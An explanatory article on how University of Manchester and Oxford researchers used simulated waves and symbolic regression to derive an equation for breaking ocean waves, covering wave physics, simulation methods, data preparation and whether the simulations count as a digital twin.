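# The Equation for Breaking Ocean Waves Found with AI at the University of Manchester

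## What did the Manchester researchers announce?

In March 2026, researchers at the University of Manchester announced that they had derived a new equation for how ocean waves break. They used artificial intelligence and a "digital twin" of the ocean, meaning a simulation detailed enough to stand in for real water. The short equation predicts how the water surface moves while a wave is breaking. A search algorithm found it by testing candidate formulas against data from simulated waves.

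A wave breaks when its crest becomes too steep to hold together and water falls down its front face. On a beach, the rising seabed causes this. Far from land, it can happen when waves of different lengths catch up with one another and pile up, forming a whitecap. The new equation concerns breaking in the open sea. Physicists have long had equations that work well for waves that do not break, but these equations fail once the crest folds over and hits the water in front of it.

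The fullest account of the work is *Discovering Boundary Equations for Wave Breaking using Machine Learning* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a preprint, or paper posted publicly before journal publication. It presents the equation, the simulations behind it and the first tests. Its lead author, Tianning (Tim) Tang, is now a lecturer at Manchester. The equation has two terms, which depend only on the shape of the water surface, the main frequency of the waves and the strength of gravity.

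The announcement and the preprint appear to concern the same equation, judging by their matching author, subject and method. This is not certain, because Tang also co-authored a paper on a different machine-learned equation for breaking waves, whose first author was Hao Xu of the Eastern Institute of Technology in Ningbo, China. According to an article in Times Higher Education, Xu's equation contains a third-order spatial derivative, a term that depends on how the curvature of the surface changes along the wave. The equation in the preprint has no such term. The preprint is the more likely basis for an announcement from Manchester, because Tang led that work, while the other paper's first author and both its corresponding authors were in Ningbo.

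### From Oxford to Manchester

Most of the work predates Tang's post at Manchester. Tang completed a doctorate in engineering science at Oxford in March 2021 and won an Eric and Wendy Schmidt AI in Science Postdoctoral Fellowship there in 2023, according to his staff profile at the University of Manchester. Thomas Adcock, of Oxford's Department of Engineering Science, was the principal investigator. The fellowship project was titled "Intelligent wave breaking characterisation with machine learning". According to the University of Oxford's project page, *Tianning Tang*, the plan was first to use machine learning to find a new definition of the start of breaking, replacing a set of empirical formulas that disagree with one another, and then to investigate whether a formula also exists for what happens after breaking starts. In the finished preprint, the formula for the breaking process is instead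 the main result, supported by a rule for where and when a wave is breaking.

Tang seems to have had the basic form of the equation early on. The slides for *What makes a wave break?* (Tang, 2025), a talk dated 30 June 2025, include what looks like an older talk, with a title page dated 28 November 2023. Both parts show an equation under the heading "Preliminary Results" with the same two terms as the one in the preprint, except that the second term has a fixed number, about 1.6, where the preprint has a factor that grows with the frequency of the waves. The two versions agree only for waves with a period of about 1.2 seconds, which are small enough for a laboratory tank. For a long ocean swell, the older version would give a correction several times too large.

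Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) presented the result in *Discovering equations that govern wave breaking evolution using scientific machine learning* at the General Assembly of the European Geosciences Union in Vienna in April 2024. The study then had four authors, from Oxford, Ningbo and the University of Western Australia, who called it "ongoing". Their abstract already contains the two main claims, that the new equation can predict how the surface changes over time even during breaking, and that the shape of the surface and the velocity of the water stop changing in step in a breaking wave. They restricted the model to spilling breakers in deep water, with all the waves travelling in one direction, but added that it "can be easily extended" to more complex breaking. Tang gave a talk at Imperial College London the same year with almost the same abstract.

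Tang submitted the preprint *Discovering Boundary Equations for Wave Breaking using Machine Learning* on 16 December 2024. In it, Tang and colleagues were more cautious about extending the equation than they had been in the conference abstract. They expected that waves travelling in several directions would need extra terms, and they warned against applying the model directly to waves that break because the water becomes shallow. They also compared their predictions with photographs of real waves in a laboratory flume, a long glass-walled channel with a paddle at one end, whereas in the abstract they had mentioned only simulations.

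By then the team had grown to ten people at six institutions. Tang, Adcock, Wouter Mostert and Mark McAllister listed Oxford's Department of Engineering Science as their affiliation. Yuntian Chen, the second corresponding author, was at the Eastern Institute for Advanced Study in Ningbo and had helped develop DISCOVER, the search program that produced the equation. Rui Cao and Adrian Callaghan were in the department at Imperial College London that owns the flume. Paul Taylor was at the University of Western Australia, Bing Tai at Jiangsu University of Science and Technology, and Yuxiang Ma at Dalian University of Technology. McAllister had also led a 2023 study of wave groups, whose published simulations served as a further test of the equation. They were a useful check because they came from a different computer model, but they were not fully independent of the project.

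None of the preprint's ten authors gave a Manchester address. Tang moved to Manchester in 2025 as Lecturer in Fluids Simulation and Digital Twins, and has held a visiting post at Oxford since April 2025. The simulations, search and tests therefore date from his time at Oxford, and Manchester's contribution can only be what he and his new colleagues have added since.

### The parts of a wave

A regular swell in the open ocean, with smooth, identical crests, can introduce most of the vocabulary. In this example, a crest passes a fixed buoy every eight seconds and lifts it three metres above calm sea level. The table lists the standard quantities for this wave, using the simplest wave theory.

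| Quantity | Symbol | Meaning | Example wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface elevation | η | Height of the water surface above its still level, at a given place and time | From −3 m to 3 m |
| Amplitude | A | Height of a crest above the still level | 3 m |
| Period | T | Time between two crests at a fixed point | 8 s |
| Frequency | f = 1/T | Number of crests per second | 0.125 per second |
| Angular frequency | ω = 2πf | Frequency in radians, with 2π radians to a full cycle | 0.79 per second |
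| Wavelength | λ | Distance from one crest to the next | 100 m |
| Wavenumber | k = 2π/λ | Number of radians of wave per metre | 0.063 per metre |
| Phase speed | λ/T | Speed at which a crest travels | 12.5 m per second |
| Steepness | kA | Amplitude relative to wavelength | 0.19 |

In deep water, the period determines the wavelength in the table through the formula λ = gT²/2π, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. The period also determines the phase speed, which equals g/ω. Water counts as deep when the bottom is too far down to affect the waves, at a depth of about half a wavelength or more, which is 50 metres for the example wave.

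The shape of the wave travels at 12.5 metres per second, while the water itself moves in near-circles and ends each cycle close to where it began. At the surface, the water moves at about 2.4 metres per second, forwards at a crest and backwards at a trough. The horizontal part of this velocity is written u and the vertical part w.

Long waves travel faster than short ones. A wave with a period of four seconds is only 25 metres long and moves at half the speed of the example wave. Oceanographers call this dispersion, and experimenters use it to make waves break on demand. They send out a wave group, a short packet of waves of slightly different frequencies, timed so that the crests all reach one point together. There they add up to one very high crest, which breaks. In the flume at Imperial, the experimenters timed the waves to start breaking in front of the middle of three cameras. The simulated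 waves that supplied the data for the equation were also groups of this kind.

A wave group contains a range of frequencies, so researchers describe it by its peak frequency, the one that carries the most energy. This is written fp, or ωp in radians per second, and the matching period is the peak period, Tp. Amplitude also varies within the group, with low crests at the front and back and higher ones in the middle. The smooth curve that bounds these crests is the envelope, B, and its height at any point is the local wave amplitude. For the regular swell in the table, the envelope would be a flat line three metres above the still water.

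In a smooth regular wave, the steepness kA is also the greatest slope of the surface, so the example wave rises at most 19 centimetres for each metre along it. A regular wave like this does not break, but the breaking groups that Tang and colleagues simulated had similar steepnesses, between 0.17 and 0.25. These nominal values understate how steep the highest crest becomes, because they use the amplitude that a group would reach if its component waves simply added together. Real crests interact as they converge, which makes the highest one sharper and steeper.

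Waves also differ in how they break. In a spilling breaker, the top of the crest tumbles gently down the front face as foam. A plunging breaker throws a jet of water forward, which curls over and strikes the surface ahead, often trapping a pocket of air. Most of the waves in the training data were spilling breakers in deep water.

### Carrying a surface forward in time

The equation, like most equations about waves, describes rates of change, which are usually written with subscripts. The symbol ηt is the rate at which the surface elevation changes over time at a fixed place. If a buoy there is rising at one metre per second, ηt is 1 metre per second. The symbol ηx is the slope of the surface along the direction of travel, x, at a fixed moment, and it could be measured from a photograph taken from the side. It is positive where the surface climbs in the direction of travel and negative where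 it drops.

The two quantities are closely related. Suppose that the example wave is travelling to the right and that the buoy sits on its front face, just ahead of a crest. To the right of the buoy the surface drops away towards the next trough, so ηx is negative, and at the steepest point it is −0.19. The buoy is also rising, because the crest is on its way. If the wave keeps its shape as it travels, the rate of rise is the phase speed multiplied by the slope, with the sign reversed:

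ηt = −(g/ω) ηx

When the wave's phase speed is 12.5 metres per second and its slope at the buoy is −0.19, the buoy rises at about 2.4 metres per second. On the back of the wave the slope is positive, so the buoy sinks.

A computer can use an equation of this form to predict how the whole surface will change. The right-hand side depends only on the current surface and the known frequency, and the left-hand side is the rate at which the surface is changing. The computer starts with the elevation at a row of points, calculates the slope at each, and uses the equation to convert the slope into a rate of rise or fall. It multiplies that rate by a short time interval and adds the result to the elevation to get the surface a moment later, then repeats the process from there. Tang's slides show this as a series of pictures of the surface at one time, the change up to the next time, and the new surface.

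The intervals have to be short, so Tang and colleagues used 320 of them for each peak period. For the eight-second wave, each interval would last a fortieth of a second, during which the steepest part of the front face rises by about six centimetres. After 320 intervals, the crest has moved forward one wavelength, to where the crest ahead of it started. Their program uses the fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, which is more accurate than simple addition and samples the rate of change four times within each interval.

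Each new surface is calculated from the previous one, so a small error can grow from step to step until the results are meaningless. Such a calculation is called unstable. Tang and colleagues identified this as the problem with the traditional equations, which become unstable when the overturning jet of a breaking wave touches the water. An equation for breaking waves has to get the rate of change roughly right at every instant and keep errors from building up over the one or two wave periods that breaking lasts.

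The simple equation above can only move a wave along without changing its shape, but real waves change shape. The standard rule for waves that are not breaking accounts for this by including the velocity of the water at the surface, u and w, so a program that uses it has to calculate the water's motion as well as the position of its surface. The machine-learned equation keeps ηt on the left and has no water velocities on the right. Its first term is the simple equation, with the group's peak frequency as ω, and its second term makes the wave travel faster where the envelope is high.

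## Why are breaking waves hard to compute?

The standard rule for waves that are not breaking is that water at the surface stays at the surface. A drop on the front face of a wave moves forwards and upwards with the water around it, but remains on the surface. *Fold catastrophe in breaking waves* (2025) lists this rule, usually called the kinematic boundary condition, first among the governing equations. Fast wave models can rely on it only until a wave breaks, so "the non-breaking condition" is a more helpful name.

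To turn the fact into an equation, imagine following one drop for a short time, Δt. The drop starts on the surface at position x. It moves forward by uΔt and up by wΔt. The surface at its new position was already higher or lower than at x, by the slope times the distance, which is ηx uΔt. During the interval, the surface there has also risen or fallen by ηtΔt. The drop is still on the surface, so its own rise must equal the sum of these two changes:

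wΔt = ηx uΔt + ηtΔt

Dividing by Δt and rearranging gives the non-breaking condition:

ηt = −uηx + w

Suppose the drop is near the crest of the eight-second example wave, on the front face, where the surface falls by 10 centimetres per metre. The drop moves with the water, forward at 2 metres per second and up at 1.05 metres per second, so in a tenth of a second it travels 20 centimetres forward and 10.5 centimetres up. The surface 20 centimetres ahead started 2 centimetres lower, so the surface there has to rise by 12.5 centimetres to meet the drop, a rate of 1.25 metres per second. The condition gives the same rate: −2 × (−0.1) + 1.05 = 1.25. The simpler equation for a wave that keeps its shape also gives 1.25, by multiplying the phase speed of 12.5 metres per second by the downward slope of 0.1.

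The derivation uses only geometry, so the condition works for steep waves as well as gentle ones. Tang checked it on simulated waves by calculating its two sides separately. They differed by less than 1% in waves that did not break, but no longer matched where a wave was breaking.

### Why potential flow is fast

With potential flow, a program needs little computation to find the water velocities, u and w, that the non-breaking condition uses at every step. Potential flow is a simplified description of water that assumes there is no viscosity, or internal friction, and that no small parcel of water spins. Under these assumptions, the velocity everywhere follows from a single quantity, the velocity potential. The program can calculate the velocity at any point between the surface and the bottom from the potential on the surface and the condition that no water passes through the bottom, so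 it doesn't have to store values for the water's interior.

At each step, the program calculates u and w at the surface and uses the non-breaking condition to move the surface. It then updates the potential using a second condition, that the pressure at the surface equals the air pressure.

According to Tang's slides, a potential-flow calculation needs fewer than 1,000 points, while a simulation of the air and water together needs about 500,000. Khait and Ma (2021) used both methods on the same waves in *Phase shifting, dispersion variation and defocusing suppression in wave breaking*. Their potential-flow model had 30 points per wavelength along the surface and 20 along the bottom. The tank was 26 wavelengths long, so the surface had about 780 points. Their simulation of air and water had 256 cells per wavelength, and the cells had to fill the whole depth of the water and the air above it.

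Ignoring viscosity makes a model only slightly less accurate before a wave breaks. *Breaking Waves in Deep and Intermediate Waters* (Perlin, Choi and Tian, 2013), a review, describes a comparison between a full simulation of a plunging breaker and a potential-flow model with small viscous terms added. The maximum velocities in the two differed by only about 1% until the jet landed.

### What happens when the crest falls

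Mostert, Popinet and Deike simulated a strong plunging breaker in detail in *High-resolution direct simulation of deep water breaking waves* (2021). Mostert later co-authored Tang's preprint. About a third of a wave period after the start, the crest began to overturn and threw out a jet. Roughly a third of a period later, the jet hit the water ahead and trapped a long tube of air. After about one full period, the tube was breaking up into large bubbles and a second jet had splashed up. The water underneath then became fully turbulent.

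Spilling breakers, which provided most of Tang's training data, are less violent. Perlin and colleagues explain that a bulge forms on the front face of the crest, small ripples appear ahead of it, and the bulge collapses into turbulence.

Many programs cannot compute a wave once it overturns. Under the jet, one horizontal position has three surface heights: the top of the jet, its underside and the water below. A program that stores one height per position cannot record all three. Other potential-flow programs follow marker points that drift with the water, so they can trace the crest as it folds over. According to Perlin and colleagues, even these programs have to stop when one part of the surface hits another. They can also fail earlier, because the markers crowd together at the crest. Khait and Ma found that this crowding made their own model unstable.

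After the impact, the assumptions behind potential flow no longer hold either. The water spins and mixes with air, and the wave loses energy, about 70% of it in the simulations by Mostert and colleagues. Potential flow has no friction, so a model based on it alone cannot remove that energy.

### The real surface and the modelled one

The non-breaking condition is based on the fact that water on the real boundary between air and water moves with that boundary. This remains true during breaking, however folded the boundary is. *Modeling Surface Wave Propagation over Meniscus and Scattering by a Surface-piercing Barrier* (2025) gives a more general form of the condition, in which the water and the surface have the same speed at right angles to the surface. This form still works where the surface has several heights at one position, and it reduces to the usual form where there is only one.

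Breaking waves are hard to compute because most fast models give the water surface only one height at each position, even during breaking, to keep the calculation simple. Once the crest has folded over, the real surface has more than one height at the same position. The modelled surface then partly differs from the real one, and the water does not have to move with it.

Suppose the tip of a jet half a metre thick passes over a point where the water stands half a metre above its still level, and the top of the jet is 2.5 metres above that level. If the model records the highest water at each position, its surface jumps by two metres as the tip passes, even though the jet came from the side and no water at that point rose that far. The model also treats the 1.5 metres of air beneath the jet as water. The water in the jet and the water below it move differently, so there is no single pair of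 velocities to put into the condition.

Tang and colleagues describe this failure as mass flowing through the modelled surface, which the non-breaking condition forbids. Trapped air is one example of this flow. They concluded that models with a single-valued surface need a different rule while a wave is breaking. The rule can be useful without describing the folded boundary, as long as it moves the modelled surface in roughly the right way.

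### The cost of simulating air and water

A two-phase simulation avoids the problem by computing the air as well as the water. It divides both into small cells and solves the Navier–Stokes equations, the basic laws of fluid motion, in every cell. It also records the fraction of each cell that is water, and the surface runs through the cells that contain both water and air. The surface does not need to have a single height at each position, so a crest can fold, hit the water and break into bubbles.

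According to Tang's slides, computing a two-dimensional wave takes three days on a computing cluster, and a three-dimensional wave takes three weeks. A two-dimensional wave here means a vertical slice through a wave with a long, straight crest. Another slide compares 3,250 core-hours, the work of one processor core for about 135 days, with two minutes on a desktop computer for the model Tang was aiming to build.

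Simulations that resolve bubbles and spray take far more computing time. Those run by Mostert and colleagues used up to 181 million cells and up to about half a million processor-hours, and the longest took 1.4 months, not counting time in the queue. Each covered a single wavelength. The program placed its smallest cells only where the surface or the flow required them, because a uniform grid of the same fineness would have needed 8.6 billion cells. Halving the size of the smallest cells required five to eight times as much computation, and another halving was not feasible for the most demanding cases.

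Simulating a breaking wave takes a lot of computation because the simulation has to cover the whole wave and also resolve the bubbles and the small eddies where the energy finally turns into heat. This range of sizes is wider for larger waves. Physicists measure it with the Reynolds number, which compares the inertia of the wave with the viscosity of the water. The highest Reynolds number in these simulations was 100,000. Breaking waves in laboratories approach a million, and the same formula gives about three billion for the 100-metre example wave.

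This gap may matter less than it seems. Mostert and colleagues found that waves lost energy at similar rates at Reynolds numbers of 40,000 and 100,000, which suggests that the rate stops depending on the Reynolds number once that number is high enough. However, they ran each turbulent flow only once and cautioned that confirming the pattern would take many runs.

Simulating in two dimensions is much faster but distorts the turbulence, which is three-dimensional. Some earlier studies found that two-dimensional simulations came within 5% of the energy loss in three dimensions. But at a Reynolds number of 40,000, Mostert and colleagues found that the peak rate of energy loss was almost twice as high in three dimensions as in two. Tang and colleagues trained their equation on two-dimensional simulations, so their data have the same distortion. It probably affects the equation less than it affects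 the energy loss, because the equation describes the position of the surface, and the differences in energy loss became large only well after the jet had landed.

Even with simplifications, two-phase simulation is impractical for a large area of sea. Khait and Ma wrote in 2021 that the computing burden limited detailed three-dimensional models to a few wavelengths. A storm contains thousands of waves, and a wave that breaks in one place may have been building up over a long distance.

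### Adding artificial damping

The older remedy is to keep the fast potential-flow model and add artificial damping wherever a wave breaks. One common version uses an eddy viscosity. Turbulent eddies mix water in a way that resembles viscosity but is much stronger, so the model treats the breaking part of the wave as if the water there were more viscous. Tian, Perlin and Choi (2010), in *Energy dissipation in two-dimensional unsteady plunging breakers and an eddy viscosity model*, based such a model on measurements of breaking waves in a tank. They estimated the eddy viscosity, ν, as:

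ν = 0.02 × HL/T

Here, H is the height the crest falls, L is the distance over which the wave breaks, and T is how long the breaking lasts. The number 0.02 comes from the experiments. The program adds terms containing ν to both surface conditions, but only in the breaking area and during breaking.

In the simplest wave theory, the term added to the non-breaking condition is 2νηxx, where ηxx measures how the surface curves. Because ηxx is negative at a crest and positive in a trough, the term lowers crests and raises troughs. The wave's height then shrinks at a rate of 2νk², so short waves die away faster than long ones.

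Suppose a wave in a tank is 1.5 metres long with a period of about one second, and its crest falls 10 centimetres as it breaks over one wavelength and one period. The formula gives an eddy viscosity of 0.003 square metres per second, which removes about 10% of the wave's height and 19% of its energy in one second. The ordinary viscosity of water is about a millionth of a square metre per second and would take about eight hours to reduce the same wave's height by two-thirds.

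The 2010 model was of little use for prediction. *Refining an eddy viscosity model for two-dimensional breaking waves in deep water* (2011) acknowledges that the user had to know in advance when, where and how strongly the wave would break. Tian, Perlin and Choi removed this requirement in *An eddy viscosity model for two-dimensional breaking waves* (2012). The new version detected breaking when the slope of the wave's front face exceeded 0.95, an angle of about 44 degrees, and estimated H, L and T from the wave's shape just before it broke. The formulas for H, L and T contain six numbers fitted to experiments, in addition to the 0.02 that Khait and Ma count as the approach's only empirical constant. The steepness threshold is a further choice.

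The method removes about the right amount of energy, as its designers intended. According to Perlin and colleagues, the 2012 version predicted the total energy loss well for three kinds of wave group, and its surface heights after breaking agreed satisfactorily with measurements. Later tests on stronger breaking found errors in the shape of the surface. Khait and Ma compared an eddy-viscosity model with a two-phase simulation for increasingly steep wave groups. The energy loss was about right, and the component waves had almost the same heights in both models. But in strong breaking, the eddy-viscosity model put the shorter components in the wrong places, and some were more than a full cycle out of step by the end of breaking in the steepest group.

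These timing errors matter because the height of the sea at any point depends on which components peak there together. In another test, Khait and Ma found errors in peak height that they considered potentially critical to safety at sea. They attributed the problem to currents and eddies created by breaking. The damping theory assumes these are weak, but they were strong in the two-phase simulations, where the short waves travelled faster than in the simplified model. Khait and Ma also tried a much cruder remedy, which was to space the marker points evenly as a wave began to break. This removed the overturning part of the crest, kept the calculation stable, and did about as well as the eddy viscosity.

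Some other models remove energy by damping the shortest components of the wave, although each component extends along the whole group while breaking happens in one place. Near the coast, modellers often treat a breaking wave as a hydraulic jump, an abrupt step in water level where fast, shallow water runs into slower, deeper water. In *Modeling of depth-induced wave breaking* (2019), Papoutsellis, Yates and colleagues imitated the energy loss in such a jump by applying an artificial pressure to the surface. *Comparing methods of modeling depth-induced breaking of irregular waves* (2019) tested two methods based on hydraulic jumps and one based on eddy viscosity against four laboratory experiments. The models reproduced the changes in the waves well, though better for regular waves than for irregular ones.

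A more recent model, in *Turbulence and energy dissipation from wave breaking* (2025), divides the water into layers and limits the slope used in the equations of motion to 0.577 (30 degrees). The surface itself can become steeper, but it cannot overturn, so a breaking wave behaves like a shock, a steep front that moves forward and loses energy. The results do not depend much on the exact limit.

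In all these methods, people choose the form of the correction and then fit or set its parameters. Tang and colleagues objected to this in potential-flow models. They also found that earlier machine-learning models, which had many tuned parameters, revealed little about the physics of breaking. They wanted to replace the non-breaking condition with one whose form came from the data. This required a large set of simulated breaking waves, each reduced to a single-valued surface.

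## How were simulated waves turned into data?

Tang and colleagues simulated 45 wave groups. They ran each one five times from slightly different starting conditions, 225 runs in all, and combined each group's five results into one surface with a single height at each position. The breaking parts of these surfaces gave more than 300,000 data points.

### Two programs for each wave

A wave group travels a long way before it breaks, and potential flow is accurate enough until then. The team therefore started each group in a fast potential-flow program, about 20 peak periods before its crests would meet. They stopped this program when the wave was close to breaking and used its result to start a two-phase simulation of the next 10 seconds, or about five to six wave periods.

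Starting the slow simulation late saves computing time, and the potential-flow stage also helps keep out unwanted waves. Each group begins as a sum of simple waves, but steep waves in real water have sharper crests and flatter troughs than such a sum. Any error in the starting shape travels away as small extra waves, which disturb the group. The team added a standard correction to the starting shape, and the potential-flow program then calculated how the shape changed as the group approached breaking. To begin the slow simulation from that point, the team set the velocity in every cell of water using more than 20,000 frequency components.

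The table gives the main settings. The wavelengths, amplitudes, cell size and spacing follow from the other values.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Length of the virtual tank | 66 m |
| Depth of the water | 5 m |
| Peak period | 1 to 2 s |
| Wavelength at the peak period | 1.6 to 6.2 m |
| Steepness, kA | 0.17 to 0.25 |
| Amplitude, if the component waves simply add up | about 4 to 25 cm |
| Smallest cell | 1 mm |
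| Positions at which the surface is recorded | 16,384, about 4 mm apart |
| Time simulated in air and water | 10 s |

These waves are laboratory-sized, and the longest is about a sixteenth as long as the 100-metre example wave. The water is five metres deep, which is at least 0.8 wavelengths, so it counts as deep water for all of them. The tank is long enough that no waves reflect off the end walls back into the group.

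The preprint gives the bandwidth of the groups, or how widely their wavenumbers spread around the peak, as 0.0046 to 0.00575 per metre, which looks wrong. A group with such a narrow spread would be several hundred metres long and would not fit in the tank. These values would suit ocean waves with periods of ten seconds or more, so the team probably scaled the groups down but reported the bandwidth from before scaling. Anyone repeating the simulations would need to find the correct bandwidth first.

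### Following air and water cell by cell

The two-phase simulations used Basilisk, a free library of programs for solving flow equations. Its main developer, Stéphane Popinet, co-authored the detailed breaking-wave simulations with Mostert and colleagues. Basilisk accounts for surface tension, which matters for small ripples and droplets.

The program locates the surface from the fraction of water in each cell, an approach called the volume-of-fluid method. At each time step, it calculates how much water flows through each side of a cell and updates the fraction. It also uses the fraction to set the cell's density and viscosity. Sea water in these simulations has a density of 1,025 kilograms per cubic metre and air about 1.2, so a half-full cell has a density of about 513.

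In each cell partly filled with water, the program draws a short straight line between water and air. It positions the line to match the fraction of water in the cell and sets the angle using the fractions in the surrounding cells. Together, these lines trace the surface, and each droplet or bubble adds a closed loop.

The cells are squares of different sizes. Basilisk starts with one square 66 metres wide and divides it into four, then divides some of the new squares again, up to 16 times. After 16 divisions, a cell is one millimetre wide. The team required cells of this size all along the surface and let the program use larger ones where little was happening.

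To check that the cells were small enough, the team repeated a simulation with finer cells and with different limits on the time step. The surface elevation, the velocities at the surface and their rates of change all changed by no more than 1%. The preprint plots this check for one wave group, with a peak period of 1.25 seconds and a steepness of 0.24, near the steep end of the range. Splashes are very sensitive to small changes, so the 1% probably applies to the main body of the wave and not to every droplet.

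The check also gives little evidence about the turbulence beneath the surface. Tang's slides describe the data as coming from direct numerical simulation, which usually means the cells are small enough to capture the finest motions in the flow. The cells here are probably too large for that. In waves of this size, the layer next to the surface where viscosity acts is between half and three-quarters of a millimetre thick, less than the width of one cell. The Reynolds number the team reported, 7 million, is 70 times the highest in the simulations by Mostert and colleagues. Tang and colleagues argued that the way a wave breaks no longer depends on the Reynolds number at this scale. If so, the missing detail should have little effect on the surface height.

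### Keeping only the highest surface

A fast wave model needs a single surface height at each position, so Tang and colleagues used ray casting. At each of the 16,384 positions, their program follows a vertical line down from above the waves and records the height where the line first meets water. This imitates a wave gauge, a probe that experimenters use to measure water height at a fixed place.

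The example below shows what happens to an overturning crest. It is a vertical slice through a wave travelling to the right. Each cell is one centimetre square, and each number is the fraction of the cell that is water. The jet is the strip of water at positions 3 and 4 with air beneath it.

| Height (cm) | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
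| 5 to 6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 to 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 to 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 to 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ray casting turns these 30 numbers into five heights: 5.5, 5, 4.5, 4 and 1 centimetres. At position 4, the line stops at the top of the jet and never reaches the lower surface.

The five heights leave out the underside of the jet, the water surface below it and the air between them. The slice contains 16 square centimetres of water, but the area under the recorded surface is 20 square centimetres because it includes the trapped air. The program also records u and w only at the top surface, so the data omit the motion of the water under the jet.

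Ray casting records splashes as part of the surface. If a droplet is flying over position 5, the line stops at the droplet, and the recorded surface has a narrow spike there. The team needed another step to remove these spikes.

### Five runs of the same wave

Breaking is chaotic, so a tiny change at the start can put the droplets and bubbles in entirely different places. The bulk of the wave is much less sensitive. To separate the bulk motion from the chaotic detail, Tang and colleagues made each wave slightly larger or smaller at the start, reran the whole two-phase simulation, and kept what the runs had in common.

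The starting surface has two parts. The first, η₁, is the sum of the simple waves, and the second, η₂, is the correction that sharpens the crests. The five starting surfaces are:

(1 + 0.005j) η₁ + (1 + 0.01j) η₂, with j = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2

The simple waves therefore change by at most 1%. The correction changes by at most about 2%, because it grows with the square of the wave's height. The team changed the velocity potential in the same way, so that the water's motion still matched its surface. For the group in the convergence check, which has a nominal amplitude of about nine centimetres, the largest change is less than a millimetre.

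At each position and time, the team then took the median of the five results, which is the middle value when sorted. The next table continues the example with invented heights in centimetres for the three positions on the right. The column for no change repeats the heights from the slice above.

| Position | −1% | −0.5% | No change | +0.5% | +1% | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
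| 3 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

At position 5, the height of 3.2 comes from a droplet, and the height of 4.0 comes from the jet, which has travelled further in the largest wave. Taking the median removes both. An average would put the surface at two centimetres, where no run has any water. At position 4, the jet has arrived in four of the five runs, so it stays in the data.

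The median also keeps the front of the jet sharp. The recorded surface drops by three centimetres between positions 4 and 5, much as it does in a single run. Averaging the runs would spread the drop over several positions and make the wave look gentler than it was in any of the five runs.

This step discards whatever appears in only one or two of the five runs at a given place and time, including most droplets and the small cavities that open in the surface. A splash that appears at the same place in three runs is kept. The step also discards how much the runs differed, so the data do not show how predictable the wave was. More runs would give a more reliable middle value, but the team stopped at five because of the computing required. According to Tang's slides, a two-dimensional wave takes three days of cluster time, so 225 runs would take almost two years one after another.

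No single run contains all three medians in the table, 4.4, 4.0 and 1.0. The median surface and its velocities therefore combine values from different runs. Each run obeys the laws of fluid motion to within the accuracy of the simulation, but the combination may not obey them exactly. For example, the total amount of water might change slightly from one moment to the next. These errors should be small where the five runs agree and largest around the splashes.

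Tang and colleagues accepted these losses because they wanted an equation for the bulk of the water. They listed the missing splashes and cavities as a limitation, and expected the small-scale mixing of air and water to follow a very different rule. The data therefore cannot be used to find an equation for spray or for the amount of air a wave traps, although trapped air does affect the recorded surface height.

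### What the data contain

Each data point records the surface elevation and the velocities of the water at the surface for one position at one moment, along with the rates at which these change along the wave and over time. The search algorithm had to find a formula that gives one of these quantities, ηt, from the others.

The team used points from the breaking region, where the non-breaking condition fails. The 300,000 points average about 6,700 per wave group, fewer than the 16,384 heights in a single snapshot of the whole tank. Many of the points are close together and nearly identical, so the variety in the data depends much more on the 45 groups than on the number of points. No wind or current acted on the groups, and their peak periods differed by at most a factor of two.

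Tang's slides give larger numbers, with over 75 cases and over a million data points. The same figures appear in the part of the slides dated November 2023, so they may describe an earlier version of the dataset. The million points may also include some outside the breaking region.

### Is it a digital twin of the ocean?

If the Manchester announcement refers to these simulations, "digital twin of the ocean" is a loose description of them. A digital twin normally represents a particular physical system, and measurements keep the digital version matched to it. *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024), a chapter of a US National Academies report on research needs, defines a digital twin as a virtual copy of a system that "is dynamically updated with data from its physical twin". Under this definition, the copy must also make predictions and inform decisions, and two-way interaction between the copy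 and the real system is central. The international standard's definition, given in nima's *What is a digital twin?*, an explainer for the British building industry, similarly requires data connections that bring the physical and digital states together at a suitable rate.

Scientists at Plymouth Marine Laboratory (PML) have run a system that fits these definitions. PML (2026) described it in February 2026 as the first operational digital twin of the ocean. For two months, robotic gliders measured conditions in the western English Channel, where harmful algae can bloom. The team fed these measurements and satellite data into a Met Office model that predicted chlorophyll and oxygen levels each day. An AI component then found where the forecast was least certain, and every 24 hours the gliders automatically received new destinations in those areas. People still had to oversee the data and the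 AI component's decisions.

The breaking-wave simulations have no such loop. They do not copy any particular wave, and they took in no measurements while they ran. The experiment in the Imperial College tank tested the finished equation and did not update the simulations. Engineers would usually call this a digital model, and "virtual wave tank" would describe it better than "ocean". The preprint's term is "in silico waves", meaning waves that exist only in a computer.

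In the Plymouth system, new measurements can correct the model when it differs from the real sea. The simulated waves had no such correction, so any error in how Basilisk represents breaking, such as the distorted turbulence of a two-dimensional flow, went into the data the algorithm learned from.

The phrase may come from Tang's job title at Manchester, which includes "Digital Twins". It could also refer to newer work, as the researchers may have built a fuller model of the sea since the preprint. The university lists a doctoral project on AI models of the ocean for offshore renewable energy, which Tang has co-supervised since 2025.

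## How did the algorithm find the equation, and what did people contribute?

Tang and colleagues found the equation with symbolic regression. In ordinary regression, a person chooses a formula and a program adjusts its numbers to fit the data. For example, an engineer might assume that the water surface rises at a rate equal to its slope times a fixed number, and use measurements to find that number. In symbolic regression, the program also searches for the formula, by combining building blocks such as η, ηx, + and × into candidates and comparing each one with the data.

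Scientists searched for equations in data by hand long before computers. Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, gives the example of Johannes Kepler, who found his third law of planetary motion by looking for patterns in thirty years of Tycho Brahe's observations. Programs that automate the search date from the 1970s. Climate researchers recently used this kind of search to derive three simple equations for how the North Atlantic Ocean, the atmosphere and rainfall interact over decades, according to MacLeod in *Using AI-Discovered Equations to Study Climate Variability*.

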